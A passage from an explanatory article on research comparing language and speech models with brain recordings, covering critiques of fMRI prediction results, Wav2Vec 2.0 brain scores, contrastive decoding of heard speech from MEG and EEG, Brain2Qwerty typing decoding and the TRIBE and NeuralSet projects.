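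Schönmann and colleagues used MEG and didn't reanalyse Caucheteux's fMRI result, but the same ambiguity applies to it. GPT-2's embeddings increase the ambiguity because each one draws on all the preceding words in the model's context, so the embedding of a word eight places ahead also contains information about the current word. Schönmann's team don't deny that the brain predicts language, and they cite many studies in which reading times and brain responses depend on how predictable a word is. They suggest using the predictability of the speech itself as a benchmark that brain activity would have to exceed.

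fMRI is poorly suited to this question because the listener has heard the next eight words by the time the blood has fully responded. The delayed copies of the activations in the regression only partly solve this problem, because each copy sums about four words. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*. They computed a version of the forecast score with about ten hours of MEG recordings and half an hour of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Adding the next word didn't improve predictions of brain activity when the current word began. It helped only after the listener had heard that next word, and the same was true of words further ahead. Adding past words improved predictions well after those words had ended.

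Azizpour and colleagues found that embeddings predicted brain activity before a word began, even after they removed the influence of the eight previous words. But the regression weights that worked best 300 milliseconds after a word began mostly failed on the activity before it. The researchers conclude that the brain wasn't activating the upcoming word's representation in advance. This doesn't rule out prediction altogether, because a prediction could take a different form from the response to the word itself. They also averaged over selected recording sites, which could hide a small effect in a few frontal areas. Still, their recordings have enough time resolution to test this, and the effect that Caucheteux reported didn't appear in them.

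The fine-tuning test avoids part of the problem, because the network received no future words when the researchers computed its brain score. But Antonello and Huth's proposal that prediction is just a good way to discover useful features could still explain the result. To guess the meaning of a word eight places ahead, a network must track the topic and events of a story, as must anyone following it. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth tested 97 sets of features from language software. Features that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, but so did features that carried over better to a system for translating English into German. Translation into German isn't a plausible account of how English speakers understand stories, so the link between prediction and brain scores doesn't by itself show that listeners understand stories by predicting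 words.

The forecast score is therefore good evidence that a window of later words improves predictions of fMRI responses, but weak evidence that the brain has predicted those words. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a 2026 commentary on the work of Schönmann's group, Antonello likewise wrote that apparent encoding of future words may come from the statistics of language.

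### Neuroscience as a guide for AI

Meta presented the result with much less caution. On 28 April 2022, almost a year before the journal article, the company announced a long-term research programme with Inria and NeuroSpin to compare language models with the brain. In the announcement, *Building AI That Processes Language as People Do*, Meta listed as a discovery that the brain anticipates words far ahead, while most models learn to predict only the next one.

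King, Caucheteux, Théo Desbordes and Alexandre Défossez gave a longer account in Meta AI's *Studying the brain to build AI that processes language as people do* (2022). They began by noting that a child needs only a few examples to grasp that "orange" is both a fruit and a colour, while the AI systems of the time needed many more. The similarities between models and brains reassured them that self-supervised learning was a good route to human-level AI, and they looked to the differences for ways to improve it. A model could complete "Once upon a" with "time", they wrote, but was still limited in anticipating ideas and plots, which they believed people do automatically. They hoped that "neuroscience will guide the development of more intelligent AI", and that AI would in turn help explain the brain. They also promised to release their models, their code and a new dataset that NeuroSpin was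 recording for the programme.

In the comprehension study, when the researchers limited GPT-2's first layer to the last ten words, its match with the brain became a better guide to how well people had understood the story. They suggested designing transformers so that early layers see only nearby words and deeper layers see further back. In the 2023 paper, they recommended training models to predict at several distances and levels of abstraction, arguing that exact words soon become unpredictable, while the meaning of what follows may not. But they called their own version "rudimentary" and said it still needed larger-scale tests on language tasks.

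They also suggested that the lack of such predictions might explain why language models fell short of people. Models had trouble with long stories, summaries and coherent dialogue, and those trained only to predict the next word wrote bland text or got stuck in loops. They often chose the wrong verb form in nested phrases such as "the keys that the man holds are here". This was a fair description of GPT-2 and other models of its time, but current models write long stories, summarise whole books, sustain long conversations and rarely make such grammatical errors.

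Developers achieved this mostly by scaling up next-word prediction, with larger networks, more text and longer contexts. They then trained the models on example answers and people's preferences between answers, and used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Llama 3, which Caucheteux later worked on, also began with next-word prediction and then learned from examples and human preferences. None of these steps requires a network to predict the representation of a distant word, so fixing the failings on the 2023 list did not require the remedy that the paper proposed. A model may still learn to look ahead, because the next word often depends on where a sentence or an argument is going.

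## Speech models and the decoding of heard speech

GPT-2 and most of the other networks that Caucheteux compared with the brain learned from text, which makes them an implausible account of how people learn language. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* that GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text amount to several lifetimes of reading. A young child learns to pick out a language's sounds and words from a few hundred hours of speech. At the rate of the study's English stories, about 9,000 words an hour, 600 hours of speech would contain about 5 million words, compared with roughly 7 billion in 40 gigabytes of English text. A child also has to find the words in continuous sound, whereas text is already divided into letters and words.

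Juliette Millet and Caucheteux, who share first authorship, therefore tested whether a network could come to resemble the brain by learning from a realistic amount of raw speech, without transcripts.

### Learning from raw sound

They used Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that Facebook researchers had published in 2020. Its training resembles a fill-in-the-blank exercise on sound. The input is the waveform of a recording, 16,000 numbers per second. The first layers turn this into a list of 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, and another component assigns each list an entry in a dictionary of sounds built during training. Training hides stretches of the recording, and twelve transformer layers use the surrounding sound to identify the dictionary entry that belongs in each gap, from a set containing the right one and others from the same recording. A second objective rewards the network for using many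 different entries, because the exercise would be trivial if every sound had the same one.

Millet and colleagues trained separate copies of the network on French, English and Mandarin, and a fourth on sounds that involved no people, not even laughter. Each copy had about 600 hours of audio, which the researchers judged roughly comparable to the amount of speech an infant hears while first acquiring language. Unlike a child, who hears most sentences once, the network went over the same recordings repeatedly in 400,000 training steps.

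They compared the networks with fMRI recordings of 412 people listening to audiobooks in their native language: 351 English speakers, 33 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers. Most of the English speakers' recordings came from the Narratives collection, and the other participants listened to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. They again used the brain score as the measure.

Wav2Vec 2.0 predicted activity in nearly the whole cortex, and best in the auditory areas. The first transformer layers matched those areas most closely, while deeper layers matched the superior temporal sulcus and the inferior frontal gyrus, which handle more abstract aspects of speech. Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, independently found a similar ordering with four speech networks, so it probably doesn't depend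 on the details of Wav2Vec 2.0. Millet and colleagues also trained copies of Wav2Vec 2.0 on labelled recordings to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. These scored slightly lower, by 0.002, than the copies trained without labels, which suggests that a network can reach this degree of resemblance to the brain without labels.

### Native, foreign and non-speech training

Comparing the different copies gave an estimate of how much of the match came from learning a particular language. On average across the cortex, training on non-speech sounds raised the brain score by 0.006 over an untrained network. Training on a foreign language added 0.002, and training on the listener's own language another 0.002.

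A listening test with 386 French and English speakers showed the same specialisation in behaviour. In each trial, participants heard two speech sounds and judged which of them a third sound resembled more. They did better with sounds from their own language, just as the networks did better with sounds from the language they had trained on. The networks were more accurate than the people overall, perhaps partly because the participants took the test online and their attention wandered.

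The gains in brain score are consistent across hundreds of listeners but small. In the upper temporal areas, the untrained network reached 67% of the native-language network's score, and the one trained on non-speech sounds reached 87%. So most of the match there doesn't depend on training on speech in any language. Millet and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that the auditory cortex is also tuned to the non-speech sounds it constantly receives.

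The native-language advantage also has two possible explanations. Every participant heard a story in their own language, so the native network was always the one trained on the language of the recording. It may have scored higher because the listeners' brains were specialized for that language, or because it represented the recording better, regardless of who was listening. Scanning people as they listen to a language they don't know would help to distinguish these explanations.

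Wav2Vec 2.0 models hearing better than understanding. It reached 74% of the noise ceiling in and around the auditory area of Heschl's gyrus, but only 19% on average across the brain. Millet and colleagues think one reason for the gap is that it encodes much less about meaning than text-based models do, as other researchers had found. Its transformer layers can also use sound from later in the recording, which a listener hasn't heard yet.

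### From predicting brain activity to decoding it

A brain score measures how well a network's activations predict a brain recording. Decoding is the reverse, an attempt to recover what a person heard from the recording. In *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues did this with MEG and scalp EEG, neither of which requires surgery. Caucheteux is the second of five authors. She built the part of the system that represents speech and the pipeline that evaluates the results, and wrote the paper with Alexandre Défossez and Jean-Rémi King.

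The team tried the obvious approach of training a network to reconstruct the sound, using the Mel spectrogram, which charts how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The reconstructions mostly showed that someone was speaking, but not what they said. This training gives equal importance to every frequency, including those that don't help distinguish one sentence from another.

Contrastive training sets an easier task, which is to pick the right piece of speech out of a group. It works as follows:

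1. Wav2Vec 2.0 converts each three-second segment of speech into a table of numbers, Y. The team used a version already trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages.
2. A second network converts three seconds of brain recording into a table of the same size, Z. The recording starts 150 milliseconds after the sound, to allow for the brain's delay. One layer of this network is specific to each participant, and everyone shares the others.
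3. For each candidate segment, the system multiplies the entries of Z by the matching entries of Y and adds up the products. The total, written ⟨Z, Y⟩, is high when the two tables have similar patterns.
4. The totals become probabilities, and training adjusts the brain network to raise the probability of the segment that the person actually heard.

The probability of candidate j is

p(j) = exp⟨Z, Yⱼ⟩ / Σₖ exp⟨Z, Yₖ⟩

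where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose there are three, with totals of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training error is minus the logarithm of the right candidate's probability, so it is 0.41 if the first candidate is right and 1.41 if the second is. To reduce the error, the network has to make Z more like the right segment and less like the others.

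During training, the wrong candidates are the other segments in the same batch of 256. During testing, the candidates are all the segments in the test set, which the network has not trained on.

### How well it works

The team combined four public datasets, with 175 healthy volunteers in total. The table shows the share of recordings for which the correct segment was among the system's ten most likely candidates, and the share for which it ranked first.

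| What people heard | Method | People | Candidates | Top ten | Top-ten chance | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | MEG | 27 | 1,363 | 70.7% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Dutch sentences and word lists | MEG | 96 | 1,270 | 67.5% | 0.8% | 36.8% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | EEG | 19 | 1,842 | 17.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | EEG | 33 | 190 | 25.7% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

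The EEG score of 17.7% for *The Old Man and the Sea* is a stronger result than the 25.7% for *Alice in Wonderland*, because it is more than thirty times chance, while the *Alice* score, with only 190 candidates, is about five times chance. MEG still performed much better than EEG when Défossez and colleagues matched the number of people, the number of sensors and the recording time, although its top-ten accuracy fell to just over 30%. The comparison is imperfect because different people had heard different material.

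Accuracy also varied widely between individuals. The best participant in the English MEG dataset had a first-choice accuracy above 80%, twice the average. Press reports from 2022, including Science News' *An AI can decode speech from brain activity with surprising accuracy*, give a slightly higher overall top-ten accuracy of 73%. That figure comes from the preprint, which covered 169 people and a different set of test segments.

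Contrastive training made the largest difference. On the English MEG recordings, reconstructing the spectrogram gave a top-ten accuracy of 12.4%. Contrastive training to match spectrograms raised this to 55.1%, and using Wav2Vec 2.0's representations instead of spectrograms raised it to 70.7%. Removing the participant-specific layer lowered accuracy to 47.0%.

The team also concluded that the decoder relies mainly on words and their context, because those features best predicted the probability it assigned to the right answer. This conclusion is probably too strong. Matching the spectrogram, which describes only sound, was enough to reach more than three quarters of the full system's accuracy on these recordings. The decoder may depend a good deal on the rhythm and loudness of speech, which differ from one three-second segment to the next.

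According to the supplement to *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, the MEG decoder did nearly as well with new words as with words in its training data. In the English dataset, top-ten accuracy was 64% for new words and 70% for the others. With EEG, it was below 10% for new words and more than 30% for the others. Isolated words were much harder to decode than continuous speech. The system picked the right word from 50 options in 22.7% of cases (chance is 2%), and the right segment of continuous speech from 50 options in more than 72% of cases.

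### Why this isn't mind reading

The system always picks its answer from a list of known audio segments, so it would produce one even if the person had heard something else or was silently thinking of a different sentence. The volunteers were listening rather than trying to communicate, and Meta acknowledged that helping patients would require extending the work to speech production. Défossez and colleagues add that a practical system would need a component that generates words without a list of candidates.

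The method also needs training data from each person, because of the participant-specific layer. In the study's preprint, *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, the team thought it unlikely that the method could be used on people without their consent, because nobody can record MEG or EEG without the person noticing, and clenching the teeth or blinking corrupts the signal badly.

### Brain2Qwerty

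King's group turned to decoding language production with Brain2Qwerty. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed briefly memorised Spanish sentences without seeing what they typed. Caucheteux isn't an author, but the paper describes the work as stemming directly from advances such as the 2023 study, and the network reuses that study's participant-specific layer.

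Brain2Qwerty works without a list of candidate sentences. One network processes half-second windows of brain recording, a transformer combines the results across the sentence, and a small language model corrects the spelling. With MEG, Brain2Qwerty got 32% of characters wrong on average, ranging from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. With EEG, the average was 67%. The language model could also correct the typist's own mistakes. One person typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the system produced the intended sentence, "El beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks").

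Much of the signal seems to come from finger movement. When the decoder got a letter wrong, it tended to choose one close to the right key on the keyboard. This makes Brain2Qwerty more a decoder of typing than of language in general, which is a problem for patients who can't move. Implants were also still far more accurate. Lévy and colleagues cite one with a character error rate below 6%.

Another project from the group, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, again used brain recordings of people reading and listening. Its method decodes words by their meaning and, unlike the 2023 system, doesn't need the sounds a person actually heard to be among its candidates.

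A second version of Brain2Qwerty followed in June 2026. It was trained on 22,000 sentences typed by nine people, each recorded for ten hours, according to *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026). It got 39% of words wrong on average, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives 22% for the best participant. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier character error rates, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. The system needs a room-sized scanner, and although Meta's abstract describes decoding from "real-time" recordings, The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reported that it can't work in real time.

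### TRIBE and NeuralSet

The group also returned to predicting brain activity, on a larger scale. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) combined networks for text, sound and video to predict fMRI responses to films. TRIBE passes the activations of all three networks through a further transformer, whereas Caucheteux had fitted a regression to one network at a time. It won the Algonauts 2025 competition for predicting brain responses. Networks for a single kind of input did well in the matching sensory areas, but the combination did better than they did in areas that integrate the senses. The text network is Llama 3.2, from the family of models Caucheteux worked on after her doctorate, though neither TRIBE paper lists her as an author.

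*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model trained on over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. It can predict brain responses to new material and in new people, with several times the accuracy of linear methods. The Decoder reported that its predictions often matched the typical response better than any one person's scan did. This is possible because a single scan contains a lot of noise.

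A model that predicts brain activity well doesn't necessarily predict behaviour. An outside test, *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), used the overall strength of TRIBE's predicted brain response as a measure of how engaging each moment of a video was. This measure didn't predict which moments viewers replayed.

Caucheteux is one of 28 authors on *NeuralSet* (King, Bel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package released in May 2026. She is listed eleventh, within a group ordered alphabetically, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed. The paper gives her affiliation as Meta, which she had left the year before, so she is probably credited for earlier contributions.

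NeuralSet automates the data preparation that studies like hers require, for which many laboratories had been writing their own code. It stores an experiment as a table of events, such as a scan or a spoken word, each with a start time and a duration. It loads the recordings and computes the network activations only when an analysis needs them, aligns the two in time and saves the results for reuse. An example in the paper pairs fMRI recordings with activations from GPT-2, the data needed to compute a brain score. Researchers can switch to MEG or another network by changing a setting.

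*NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on this package, compares 14 network designs on 36 EEG tasks. It is a separate project, and Caucheteux did not co-author it. Large networks pretrained on unlabelled brain recordings did only marginally better than smaller ones trained for a single task. Decoding what people perceive remained difficult even for the best networks. The speech task uses the same *Alice in Wonderland* recordings as the 2023 study.
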